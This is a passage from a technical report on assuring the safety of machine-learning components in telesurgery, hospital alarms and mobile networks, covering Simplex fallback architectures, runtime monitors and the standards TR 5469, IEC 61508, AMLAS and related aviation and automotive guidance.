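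*Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (2025) studies motion scaling, which reduces the effect of delay without predicting what the surgeon will do. If the instrument moves a third as far as the hand, a 5 mm lag shrinks to about 1.7 mm, but the surgeon must move three times as far to do the same work.

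## How can the system stay safe when the learned component fails?

Testing, calibration and timing analysis can make a learned component fail less often, but they cannot rule out failure. When the component does fail, a simpler mechanism may still protect the patient if it takes over in time. The best-known design for this is Simplex, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

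### The Simplex design

A Simplex system has three parts. A high-performance controller, here the learned component, normally runs the system but has not been proved safe. A fallback does the same job less well, or brings the system to a safe stop, using rules simple enough to prove safe. A runtime monitor keeps checking the system and gives control to the fallback before the system reaches a state the fallback can't recover it from.

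Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unproven program runs first. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order, and a timer limits the wait. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, even if the fast program fails.

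A command to a robot is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is right. Sha's solution is for the monitor to reject only commands that might take the system into a state the fallback cannot handle. Similarly, the Boeing 777's complex main controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses well-understood control laws from the older 747.

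In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such a system around a neural network that balances a pole on a rotating arm. Every 2 ms, the monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pole and arm. A simple controller could still bring the pole upright while the index was below 1, so the monitor switched to it when the index reached 1. The monitor returned control to the neural network only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. After a strong push, the neural network began to lose control of the pole, and the simple controller regained it.

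The monitor also checked whether the network's output had arrived on time. Over 10,000 cycles, the complete loop took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, within the 4 ms limit.

### What engineers have to prove

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the unproven component must not corrupt the monitor or the fallback. The monitor and the fallback must run on time. The fallback must work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible.

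The monitor needs a reliable boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. Nesti and colleagues consider classifying an unsafe state as safe the most dangerous error. They simulated states along their boundary, varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5%, and the simple controller recovered the pendulum from every state tested, though they acknowledge that such sampling is no absolute guarantee. They also note that a monitor should check the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the system past the boundary between two checks. They left this step out because computing time was limited and their boundary was cautious. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes real-time reachability, a way to include this step by calculating the system's possible future behaviour within the time available.

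The switch must also happen early enough. Suppose a surgical instrument moves at 50 mm a second towards an artery 2 mm away, and the robot's monitor and controller run as often as the pendulum's. If the dangerous movement begins just after a check, up to 2 ms pass before the monitor detects it and up to 4 ms more before the next command. By then the instrument can have moved 0.3 mm. To stop within the remaining 1.7 mm, the robot must halt within 68 ms if it slows down evenly.

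*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out when engineers can retrain the learned component without repeating the safety argument. They must prove that the learned component can act only through the monitor, that the fallback is safe whenever it takes over, and that the monitor limits the chance of its list of permitted actions containing any unsafe action. Testing each proposal separately is not enough. If a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, a learned component that makes ten unsafe proposals has about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved.

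The risks of successive decisions add up. A monitor that decides every millisecond would therefore need an error probability of about 1 in 3.6 trillion per decision to stay below one error per million hours, the same limit as for the movement predictor in the earlier example. Wan and colleagues show that fixed rules avoid much of this problem, because statistical uncertainty remains only in measuring the system's state. For example, a rule that keeps an instrument out of a marked zone can be wrong only if the measured position is wrong or the zone is in the wrong place.

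### Why false alarms matter as much as misses

A Simplex system can fail because the monitor misses an unsafe output, or because the fallback fails after a switch. The rate of dangerous failures is approximately

*um* + *u*(1 − *m*)*f* + *sf*

where *u* is the number of unsafe outputs per hour, *m* the share the monitor misses, *s* the number of false switches per hour, and *f* the probability that the fallback fails after a switch.

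Suppose the learned component gives an unsafe output once every 100 hours on average, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of them. The missed outputs cause 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If the monitor also switches needlessly to the fallback once every 10 hours, and the fallback fails 1 time in 10,000, the needless switches add another 1 per 100,000 hours. The table shows this case and three variations, in failures per million hours.

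| Design | Missed errors | Fallback fails after a false switch | Fallback fails after a correct switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| Monitor misses 1 in 10,000 but switches falsely three times as often | 1 | 30 | 1 | 32 |
| Fallback fails 1 time in 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Monitor misses 1 in 20,000 and fallback fails 1 time in 500,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

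In the second row, the more sensitive monitor makes the system more dangerous. Only the last design would meet a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours.

The value of *f* has to describe the conditions in which switches occur, which may be much harder than average. For example, a monitor in a fast ambulance might react to the unusual conditions by switching to a conventional receiver like the one that failed at the highest speed in Elnashar's simulations, and the switch would then cut the connection.

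### How monitors detect unfamiliar inputs

The pendulum's monitor could use the laws of motion, but no similar equation shows whether a filter has interpreted a heart trace correctly. Monitors for such components therefore check for signs that the model is outside its competence. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor.

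The simplest check compares the operating conditions with a written list. For example, checking against a list of the pilot settings used in training would have shown that Elnashar's neural receiver was running with a setting it had not been trained on.

Another kind of check compares the input with the training data. For images, Dario and colleagues measured properties such as brightness and rejected extreme values. For radio signals, *Cognitive Digital Twins for Self-Aware Channel Estimation* (2026) proposes a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress typical signals and rebuild them. The network will usually do a poor job of rebuilding a signal unlike those in training.

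The remaining kind of monitor examines the model itself. Engineers record the ranges of the model's internal values when its answers are correct, and the monitor rejects an answer if the values fall outside these ranges.

Dario and colleagues tested all three on a small neural network that finds runways in images. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images.

| Monitor | Wrong answers still accepted (share of all images) | Correct answers rejected (share of all images) | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
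|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input compared with training data | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the number of wrong answers that got through, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have left 12% wrong answers instead of 10.5%. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance at picking out errors. The monitors were deliberately simple and the standard for a correct answer was strict, so better designs may do much better. But the researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

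On artificially damaged images, the comparison with training data was far more effective. With moderate defocus blur, the model was wrong on 42% of images, and the monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. With moderate frosted blur, the monitor missed most of the errors.

### When a dangerous input looks normal

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. A model can also fail on a familiar input. One open problem the paper describes is inputs that closely resemble the training data but have a different meaning. An example would be a dangerous heart rhythm that differs from a harmless one in a single small wave.

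Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any monitor. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let *β* be the chance that the monitor blocks it when it is safe, *α* the chance that the monitor permits it when it is unsafe, and *δ* a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the two situations look to the monitor. Then

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

If safe and unsafe situations look identical to the monitor, *δ* is zero. A monitor that permits the action in 99% of safe cases must then permit it in at least 99% of unsafe ones. This could happen if a learned compressor on a chest patch smooths away the sign of a dangerous rhythm. A monitor on the hospital's server would receive the same trace it would get from a healthy patient, and improving its software would not help. It would need the original signal or a different measurement, such as blood oxygen.

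Some monitors measure the model's error directly instead of looking for unfamiliar inputs. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a learned channel estimator. The monitor withholds some of the known pilot signals from the estimator, compares its estimate with what the receiver measured at those positions, and subtracts the expected noise. It keeps a running total that increases whenever the error is above a reference level, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

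The running total keeps the alarm from sounding at every brief fluctuation, but it takes time to build up. Suppose the reference level is 1.5, the threshold is 5, and the error jumps from 1 to 3. The total then grows by 1.5 in each measuring period and passes the threshold in the fourth. If each period lasts 10 ms, a surgical robot that sends one message per millisecond has sent 40 by then. Online calibration also takes time to respond to a change.

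In the simulations, switching to whichever estimator had the lower measured error cut the mean square error by 42 to 61% compared with always using the learned estimator. But in a test with changing conditions, the receiver lost 33 to 39% of data blocks with this form of switching, compared with 16 to 17% when it used only the conventional estimator. The size of an estimation error poorly predicted whether the receiver could decode the data. Switching based on a measure that also included the direction of the error reduced the loss to 19 to 20%, which was still slightly worse than using the conventional estimator alone.

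### When one event disables both

The calculations above assume that the learned component and its fallback fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables both. If 1 in 100 unsafe outputs came from such an event, the first design in the table would have about 100 additional failures per million hours, nearly five times its original total.

The learned component and its fallback can fail together if they share hardware. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions on one chip, with software that kept their memory and processors separate. This protects the fallback from a crash or cyberattack on the neural network's side, but not from a loss of power to the chip. They note that separate computers would take up more space, weigh more and use more power, which matters in a small robot but much less in an operating room. Shared sensors can also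 cause joint failures, since a loose electrode can send bad data to an alarm filter, its monitor and its fallback at once.

Hospitals often duplicate the network link as well. Suppose each of two links fails in 1 operation in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in 1 operation in a million. If 5% of the failures affect both links, the rate rises to about 1 in 20,000.

Contracts with two different operators do not guarantee separate links, because their cables may run through the same duct, where one digger can cut both. A 5G back-up avoids the cable into the hospital, but the base station usually has its own cable, which may lead to the same exchange. That exchange may have only one power supply. A hospital therefore needs to trace both routes from end to end, and repeat this when an operator changes its network.

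Physically separate links can still fail together if they share software. If both use the same model of router, one faulty update can disable both at once. The hospital can reduce this risk by updating one link first and leaving the other on the old version until the new version has run reliably.

Identical copies of a program also share its design faults. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where such faults are the main concern in common-cause failure and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or sensors for learned components. This makes joint failures less likely, although Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming that failures are independent still applies.

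### How mobile networks manage learned models

3GPP's procedure for learned models on the radio link resembles Simplex in some ways. It began with the study report TR 38.843, and *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its development up to Release 19 of the mobile standards.

The phone and the network first establish which learned functions or models are available. The network can then select one, activate it and monitor its performance. If performance is poor, the network can switch to another model, deactivate the function or return to the conventional method. *Rethinking AI/ML for Air Interface in Wireless Networks* (2025) adds that monitoring should also identify the cause of a problem, so that engineers can, for example, retrain only the faulty part.

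Release 18 laid the foundations, and Release 19 added binding specifications for models that run entirely in either the phone or the network. These specifications cover choosing radio beams, predicting channel conditions and estimating a user's position. Models split between the phone and the network are still under study for later releases. With split models, the phone and the network must coordinate any return to the conventional method, because the network cannot decode a compressed message if only one side has switched.

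This procedure protects the quality of the service but does not guarantee safety. According to 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, its objective is to "improve network performance and user experience". The measures Gao and colleagues list include throughput, prediction accuracy, signalling overhead and computing cost, but not a rate of dangerous failures, a limit on missed faults or a maximum time for returning to the conventional method. The main measure for positioning is the error at the 90th percentile, so one emergency caller in ten could be much further from the estimated position without affecting the result.

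Simplex also switches before a limit is crossed, whereas performance monitoring often detects a fault from its consequences. If a robot's packet loss rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the next loss will come after ten seconds on average, and the network needs several losses to detect the change. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) notes that 3GPP has concentrated on monitoring model outputs. The paper recommends monitoring inputs too, which could reveal a change of environment earlier.

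For 6G, Gao and colleagues propose research on management methods that work at larger scale and on models that perform several tasks. Using one model to estimate the channel, choose the beam and locate the user could save computing power. But a fault in that model could impair all three functions, so each would need a fallback that did not depend on the others.

A hospital needs further evidence before it can treat 3GPP's return to the conventional method as its safety fallback. Even with a black channel, the hospital needs a safe response when messages stop.

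### When a person is the fallback

In telesurgery, that response is usually a local surgeon at a second console. Sha, however, counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. One of Sha's examples is a pump that gives painkillers when the patient presses a button and must stay safe even if the patient misuses it. The safety of a telesurgery system, by contrast, depends on a person acting correctly.

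In the operations between Shanghai and Kuwait, the system could transfer control in under five seconds. An instrument moving at 50 mm a second would travel up to 250 mm in that time, so a person cannot take over in time to stop a sudden wrong movement. An automatic limit has to stop the robot first, and the surgeon can then continue the operation.

The five seconds also cover only the technical transfer. The surgeon still has to notice the problem, understand the situation and decide what to do. Suppose a bleeding vessel needs attention within 30 seconds, and the surgeon takes ten seconds to understand the situation. If the surgeon is already at the console, 15 seconds remain for the first action. If the surgeon is two minutes away, the fallback can't meet the 30-second limit.

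None of the remote operations reported by Wang and colleagues or by Aldousari and colleagues required a takeover, so they don't show how long a surgeon needs to take over or how often a takeover succeeds.

A nurse may take much longer to reach the patient than the network takes to deliver the alarm. An acknowledgement from the nurse's phone shows only that the alarm reached the phone, so the system should alert a second person if the nurse does not respond in time. A fallback that lets every alarm through can also overload the nurse. Suppose a learned filter reduces 200 alarms per eight-hour shift to 20, and each takes two minutes to check. If the filter fails and the system falls back to sending all 200, the time needed to check them rises from 40 minutes to almost seven hours, and the nurse may reach a patient in danger too late.

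People also get less practice at taking over as the system becomes more reliable. If a robot stops once in 100 hours and an operation takes two and a half hours, a local surgeon who attends 40 operations a year will take over about once a year. If the robot stops once in 10,000 hours, the surgeon would take over about once a century. The trial by Wang and colleagues was too short to show whether local surgeons lose skill after years of mostly watching.

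Regular drills can maintain and measure surgeons' skill at taking over. The earlier example assumed that a prepared surgeon makes injury from a stop 100 times less likely, so at most 1 takeover in 100 may fail. By the zero-failure rule, a hospital would need about 300 consecutive successful drills to show this with 95% confidence. After 60, it could claim only that fewer than 1 in 20 takeovers fail, and the network would then have to cause no more than one stop every 50 hours, instead of one every 10 hours.

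## How are assurance standards for learned functions being developed?

A hospital that has tested and calibrated a learned alarm filter, and drilled its staff to handle its failures, still has to decide whether these measures are enough. For conventional safety software, an assessor makes this judgment using an assurance standard, which sets out the development steps and evidence a safety function needs. Machine learning does not fit the established standards well, and committees are now trying to extend them.

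### What a trained model cannot supply

Conventional standards assume that developers write a complete specification, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and then test both. For example, an assessor can find the requirement "sound the alarm if the heart rate stays above 150 beats a minute for ten seconds" in the specification, read the code that implements it, and check the tests at 149 and 151.

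*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical report usually called TR 5469 and adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes how requirements tracing fails for learned models. The training data take the place of the specification, so there are no separate statements to trace. A developer may add 500 recordings of a rare heart rhythm so that a filter learns to recognise it, but no identifiable part of the finished model corresponds to those recordings.

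Protective measures also interfere with each other. In conventional software, engineers usually design each measure so they can test it separately, but adding training data to correct one weakness of a learned filter may undo the correction of another.

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. An ordinary neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a test with a single heart trace can run every line of its code. Coverage is then 100%, although the test has hardly examined the parameters, which contain what the network has learned about heart rhythms.

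Even specifying what the model should do can be hard. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian. Its developers would have to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. A requirement to detect every dangerous heart rhythm raises the same difficulty.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The software part of IEC 61508, IEC 61508-3, whose current edition dates from 2010, mentions artificial intelligence in one row of a table of design techniques. According to *AI at work* (2021), the row gives no recommendation for or against AI at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the standard recommends against AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI can make a design harder to understand, predict and verify. The alarm function in the earlier example is on the boundary between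 SIL 1 and SIL 2, so a hospital that wanted slightly fewer missed alarms would move it into SIL 2, where the standard recommends against AI.

However, the standard's "not recommended" row covers only the use of AI to correct faults that a system has detected in itself, which is not what an alarm filter does. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* nevertheless treats the row as advice against AI in general. The difference matters less than it seems, because a learned filter would still have to meet the standard's other requirements for specification, traceability and testing. Developers may also use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it to the assessor.

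The same paper finds similarly strict rules in standards for railways, machinery and the process industry, and lists nuclear and aviation standards among those that rule out AI at high safety levels. It names ISO 26262, for road vehicles, as the only safety standard that allows AI, because that standard does not mention AI. A car maker can therefore use a neural network, but the standard gives no guidance on how to show that the network is safe.

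Functional safety standards first determine a safety integrity level (SIL), then use it to select the measures that developers must apply against software faults. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) argues that this approach can hardly work for machine learning and proposes assurance cases instead. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

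### The 2026 revision

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. National committees voted on a draft of Part 3, the software requirements, between February and May 2025 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025). IEC lists the final votes on Part 3 and on Part 1, the general requirements, as closed on 13 November 2026. Its entries for the two parts don't give the results and still show the 2010 edition as the published one.

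The revision clarifies which kinds of AI the standard covers but leaves most of the detail to other documents. It sorts software by "technology class", a scheme from TR 5469. Class I covers software that existing standards can handle, class II covers software that needs additional methods, and class III covers software for which no adequate methods are known. BSI's draft of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* applies to class I directly, but to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still being written. BSI's draft of Part 3 mentions classes II and III in the same clause as class I, but does not make clear on what conditions they are included.

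IEC's list of changes to Part 3 does not mention AI. It does mention new guidance on "data driven systems", but the corresponding annex in the 2025 draft concerned systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a table of settings, rather than machine learning.

TR 5469 noted that the row on AI for fault correction was under review. Whatever the outcome, a developer of a class II alarm filter will depend mainly on TS 22440.

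### How TR 5469 classifies a learned component

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. A model can be part of a safety function, control equipment that a conventional safety function guards, or help engineers design and develop a safety function. TR 5469 divides these uses into six usage levels, and the table gives hospital examples of them.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
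| A1 | In a safety-relevant system, with automated decisions | A filter that suppresses alarms |
| A2 | In a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions | A diagnostic model that tells a technician an electrode may be loose |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | A model that proposes the thresholds of a rule-based alarm |
| B2 | Used only in development; no automated decisions | A model that suggests test cases |
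| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A scheduler whose delays trigger safety stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A scheduler for visitors' internet on a separate network |

A filter that suppresses alarms by itself belongs to level A1. If it is a deep neural network, it is probably class II or III. TR 5469 gives no numerical test for deciding between them. The filter is class II if the developer can identify the properties it needs and find methods that establish them, which may become clear only late in the project. TR 5469 offers no accepted way to use a class III model at levels A to C.

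A component can also contain parts of different classes. The software libraries that run the filter can be class I even if the trained model is not. A simple linear model can be class I as a whole if engineers can inspect and justify its parameters. By that reasoning, the unfolded radio receiver with 30 trained parameters would be a much better candidate for class I than the one with 440,000.

A scheduler's level depends on the application it serves. In a factory with a black channel, where the devices at each end check every message, a slow scheduler can stop a machine but cannot make it run dangerously. The scheduler is therefore at level C, which in TR 5469 includes any AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the scheduler carries a heart monitor's only alarm, a delay can itself cause harm, and there is a strong case for treating the scheduler as part of the safety function,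 at level A1. Level D applies only if engineers isolate the scheduler so that it cannot affect the safety function.

The scheme also restricts learning during operation to level D. At levels A to C, the model may learn only during development, so a radio receiver that keeps adapting to its surroundings, like the one Obeed and Jian tested, would fall outside the scheme at those levels.

### Properties and techniques

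For class II components, TR 5469 first identifies the properties the system needs, then uses them to determine methods and acceptance criteria. It discusses how independently the system acts, how well people can understand it, how complex and changeable its surroundings are, how it responds to malicious inputs, how hardware faults affect it and how mature the technology is.

Besides shifts in the input data, TR 5469 covers concept drift, in which the correct answer for a given input changes. If doctors decide that a rhythm they used to ignore needs attention, the filter's old answer becomes wrong even though the heart traces look the same.

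Human supervision can also add risk. TR 5469 describes a driver who does not know that the road is icy, cannot understand why an autonomous car is driving so carefully, and takes control. A nurse might similarly switch off a filter without understanding why it is cautious. An explanation may not solve this, since it can be clear but inaccurate or incomplete.

An annex discusses how far the techniques in IEC 61508-3 suit the parts of an AI system that existing standards can cover.

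| Technique | Assessment in TR 5469 |
|---|---|
| Coding standards | Suitable for the libraries that run a model, very difficult for the model itself |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code, hardly possible for the whole application |
| Probabilistic testing | Suitable, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
| Guaranteed maximum cycle time | Suitable |
| Stateless design, in which software keeps no memory of earlier inputs | Not appropriate |
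| Impact analysis before a change | Suitable; developers should plan foreseeable changes in advance |

"Suitable" means only that the requirement makes sense for AI, not that developers can always meet it.

### From a report to requirements

TR 5469 is informative, so developers cannot comply with it as they would with a standard. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. It began as a single project, described in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, and now has three parts.

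| Part | Content | Recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered as a project on 6 May 2024 |
| 2 | Guidance | Registered as a project on 6 May 2024 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft; comment period closed on 11 April 2026 |

The dates for Parts 1 and 2 come from the entries for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* and *Part 2*, and both parts may have advanced since then. *Part 3* gives the later date for the examples. A committee draft still needs revision and a further vote before publication.

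All three parts cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing them and will also consider how security threats can affect safety. Splitting the work between these parts and IEC 61508 is sensible, because machine learning methods change faster than a general standard that went 16 years without a new edition. But the split means the new edition of IEC 61508 could appear before the specification it relies on for class II.

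### AMLAS, stage by stage

Developers who need a method now can use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It is guidance rather than a formal standard. It divides the work into six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the assurance case. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find problems in a later one.

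Researchers from York and Imperial College London tested AMLAS in health care by using it to examine the AI Clinician, a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They defined four hazardous treatment decisions and checked how often the model recommended them for patients in a database. The model recommended three of them less often than human clinicians had made them, and there was no significant difference for the fourth. The researchers then changed the training objective to penalise hazardous decisions, which made the model safer without reducing its overall performance. The study used past records, so it did not show what would happen if doctors followed the model's advice.

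The alarm filter can illustrate the whole process. All test results below are invented.

In the first stage, scoping, the developers describe the system, its surroundings and the safety requirement for the learned component. Here the hazard is a dangerous rhythm without an alarm, and the filter's share of the permitted misses is 5 in 10,000. The system is intended for adult patients on general wards, with one type of chest patch. A simple rule outside the filter sounds the alarm if the heart appears to have stopped, whatever the filter's output.

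**2. Safety requirements for the model.** The developers turn the system requirement into measurable requirements for the model. AMLAS distinguishes performance from robustness, which is how well performance holds up when conditions vary. The filter may miss at most 5 in 10,000 dangerous rhythms (performance) and must meet the same limit when patients move or an electrode is partly loose (robustness). It must also produce its output within two seconds. Cardiologists check that the list of dangerous rhythms is complete, because a model can satisfy every written requirement and still miss a rhythm nobody listed.

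**3. Data management.** AMLAS requires developers to specify and justify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the filter, relevant data come from the same type of patch. Complete data include every listed rhythm, with and without movement. Two cardiologists label each trace independently to make the labels accurate. Balanced data include enough examples of each rhythm, even if rare rhythms are then more common in training than on the ward.

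The developers then divide the data into separate sets for training, their own tests and final verification. No patient may appear in more than one set, or the filter could pass by recognising individual patients. TR 5469 adds a useful check for each hazard identified earlier. The developers ask whether the data include the hazard, cover its reasonable variations, contain enough examples of each variation, and yield stable results when an input changes slightly.

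**4. Model learning.** The developers choose a type of model, train it and record their reasons. They might choose a small network because its timing is easier to analyse, and set its alarm threshold using dangerous rhythms alone. They compare versions on their own test set, which gradually loses its value as independent evidence because they keep choosing whichever version does best on it.

**5. Verification.** Testers who did not develop the model test it on the data that the developers have not seen. Suppose they use 6,000 dangerous rhythms, each from a different patient, in the proportions in which they occur on the wards. If the filter misses none, the result supports the limit of 5 misses in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The testers may also be able to prove mathematically that very small changes to particular traces cannot change the filter's answer, but they cannot prove this way that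 the answer is correct.

**6. Deployment.** The developers connect the filter to the real system and test it there. For the first three months, the filter suppresses no alarms, and staff record which ones it would have suppressed. In a 500-bed hospital, about 1,100 dangerous rhythms would occur in that time. Once the filter starts suppressing alarms, a monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs and nurses review a sample of the suppressed alarms.

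### A short assurance case for the filter

The main claim is that this version of the filter is acceptably safe for adults on general wards. It rests on several smaller claims.

| Claim | Context | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses at most 5 in 10,000 dangerous rhythms | Adults, one type of patch, one software version | No misses in 6,000 rhythms from 6,000 patients at four hospitals | Few examples of the rarest rhythm; other hospitals may differ |
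| A late output cannot hold back an alarm | The hospital's own server | A separate timer lets the alarm through after two seconds; it worked in 300 of 300 staged failures | The timer could still fail in up to 1% of cases |
| The safety argument stays valid after a change | New patches, software or patient groups | The hospital repeats the affected tests before use | An outside supplier may change something without saying so |
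| Staff will discover if the filter gets worse | Filter in normal use | Input monitor and regular review of suppressed alarms | A dangerous trace can look ordinary to both |

The first row shows why the table should include the doubts. In the earlier example, one rare rhythm accounted for one in every 2,000 dangerous events. A test of 6,000 such events would contain three examples of it on average. A filter that always missed this rhythm would still have a 5% chance of passing, because the test might contain no examples of it. Even if the test contained three and the filter caught them all, the filter could still miss as many as 63% of such cases.

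An assessor could therefore accept the overall failure rate and still reject the claim for patients at risk of this rhythm. The hospital could collect more recordings from specialist heart centres, exclude those patients from filtering, or add a simple rule that lets the alarm through whenever the rhythm is suspected. The test result alone, "no misses in 6,000", would not have prompted any of these choices.

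### Aviation and road vehicles

Other industries have developed similar requirements in different ways. In 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. The applicant must define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the model may operate, and show that the data are complete and representative of it. The model does not learn after approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment.

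The international standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard for aviation products, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard, still a draft in 2025, also focuses on models that do not learn in service.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on learned functions for car makers. A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without one.

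| Document | Data | Operating limits | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Complete and representative; separate sets for training and testing | Defined in advance and monitored in use | The approved model is frozen; a new version needs fresh evidence |
| ARP6983/ED-324 draft | Managed as part of the development process | Defined for the learned part as well as the whole system | No learning in service |
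| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety life cycle for data sets, including analysis of gaps | Derived from the vehicle's intended use | Monitoring after release, with renewed assessment after changes |

An alarm filter would benefit most from a defined operational design domain. A usable definition would specify the patient group (such as adults on general wards), the type of patch, the sampling rate, the permitted amount of missing data and whether patients may have pacemakers. Software can check most of these conditions for every patient and stop filtering when one is not met. A frozen model is easier to assess, but it cannot adapt to gradual changes on the ward, so the hospital has to detect them in some other way.

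### Is there a telecommunications standard?

Telecommunications bodies appear to have no comparable safety assurance standard for learned network functions. The ITU has an architecture for using machine learning in networks, ETSI has baseline security requirements for AI, and 3GPP has procedures for managing models on the radio link. These documents help operators build, secure and replace models, but they do not set a tolerable rate of dangerous failures or require a safety argument.

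The gap matters mainly where a black channel is not enough, as with a heart monitor or a surgical robot that cannot stop safely. In those cases, a supplier of a learned scheduler would have to borrow methods from elsewhere.

The draft software part of IEC 61508, published by BSI, explicitly counts "software in communication networks" as safety-related when it forms part of a safety-related system. A hospital that runs its own private 5G network could use this as the basis of a contract with its supplier, but an ambulance service on a public network has much less leverage.

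### Does following a process make a model safe?

Critics often object that these standards certify how people worked rather than how well the product performs. A developer can document every data set, hold every review and still deliver a filter that misses too many rhythms. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, warns in its preface that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. TR 5469 also relies heavily on process. Where people cannot understand a trained model, it recommends judging the model's safety indirectly, from how the developers built it.

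Supporters of these standards can answer that performance tests miss problems that only a review of the process reveals. A filter tested on patients who also appeared in its training data may achieve a perfect score, and the overlap would be visible in the data records but not in the score. The standards also allow performance targets, since TR 5469 accepts probabilistic testing against a target probability.

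How far process evidence can be relied on depends on the component. The alarm filter can be tested on 6,000 dangerous rhythms, so a hospital has little reason to accept good documentation in place of a measured miss rate. Neither tests nor process evidence can be enough for the movement predictor, so its safety has to depend on simpler parts that limit what it can do.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has criticized assurance cases, arguing that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that those who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious design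 flaws.

Defenders reply that this was a badly made safety case, and that a good one includes the arguments against its own claims. Some methods require authors to list defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one or record it as unresolved. Checklists are open to the same bias, because a developer who wants approval can tick boxes generously, whereas an assurance case at least lets critics examine and challenge the reasoning.

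That reply holds only if there is a critic, because the developers in the example above have an incentive to keep the column of remaining doubts short. The hospital could have an independent assessor with access to the raw test results fill in that column, and make approval depend on how the developers respond to the doubts it lists.

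## What do medical regulators require of learned components and their networks?

A hospital can choose whether to ask for an assurance case, but a company must comply with medical device law to sell a medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before they go on sale. In the European Union, independent organisations approved by national authorities, called notified bodies, check all but the lowest-risk devices. Both systems place most duties on the manufacturer and hardly any on the network operator.

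### Device or network?

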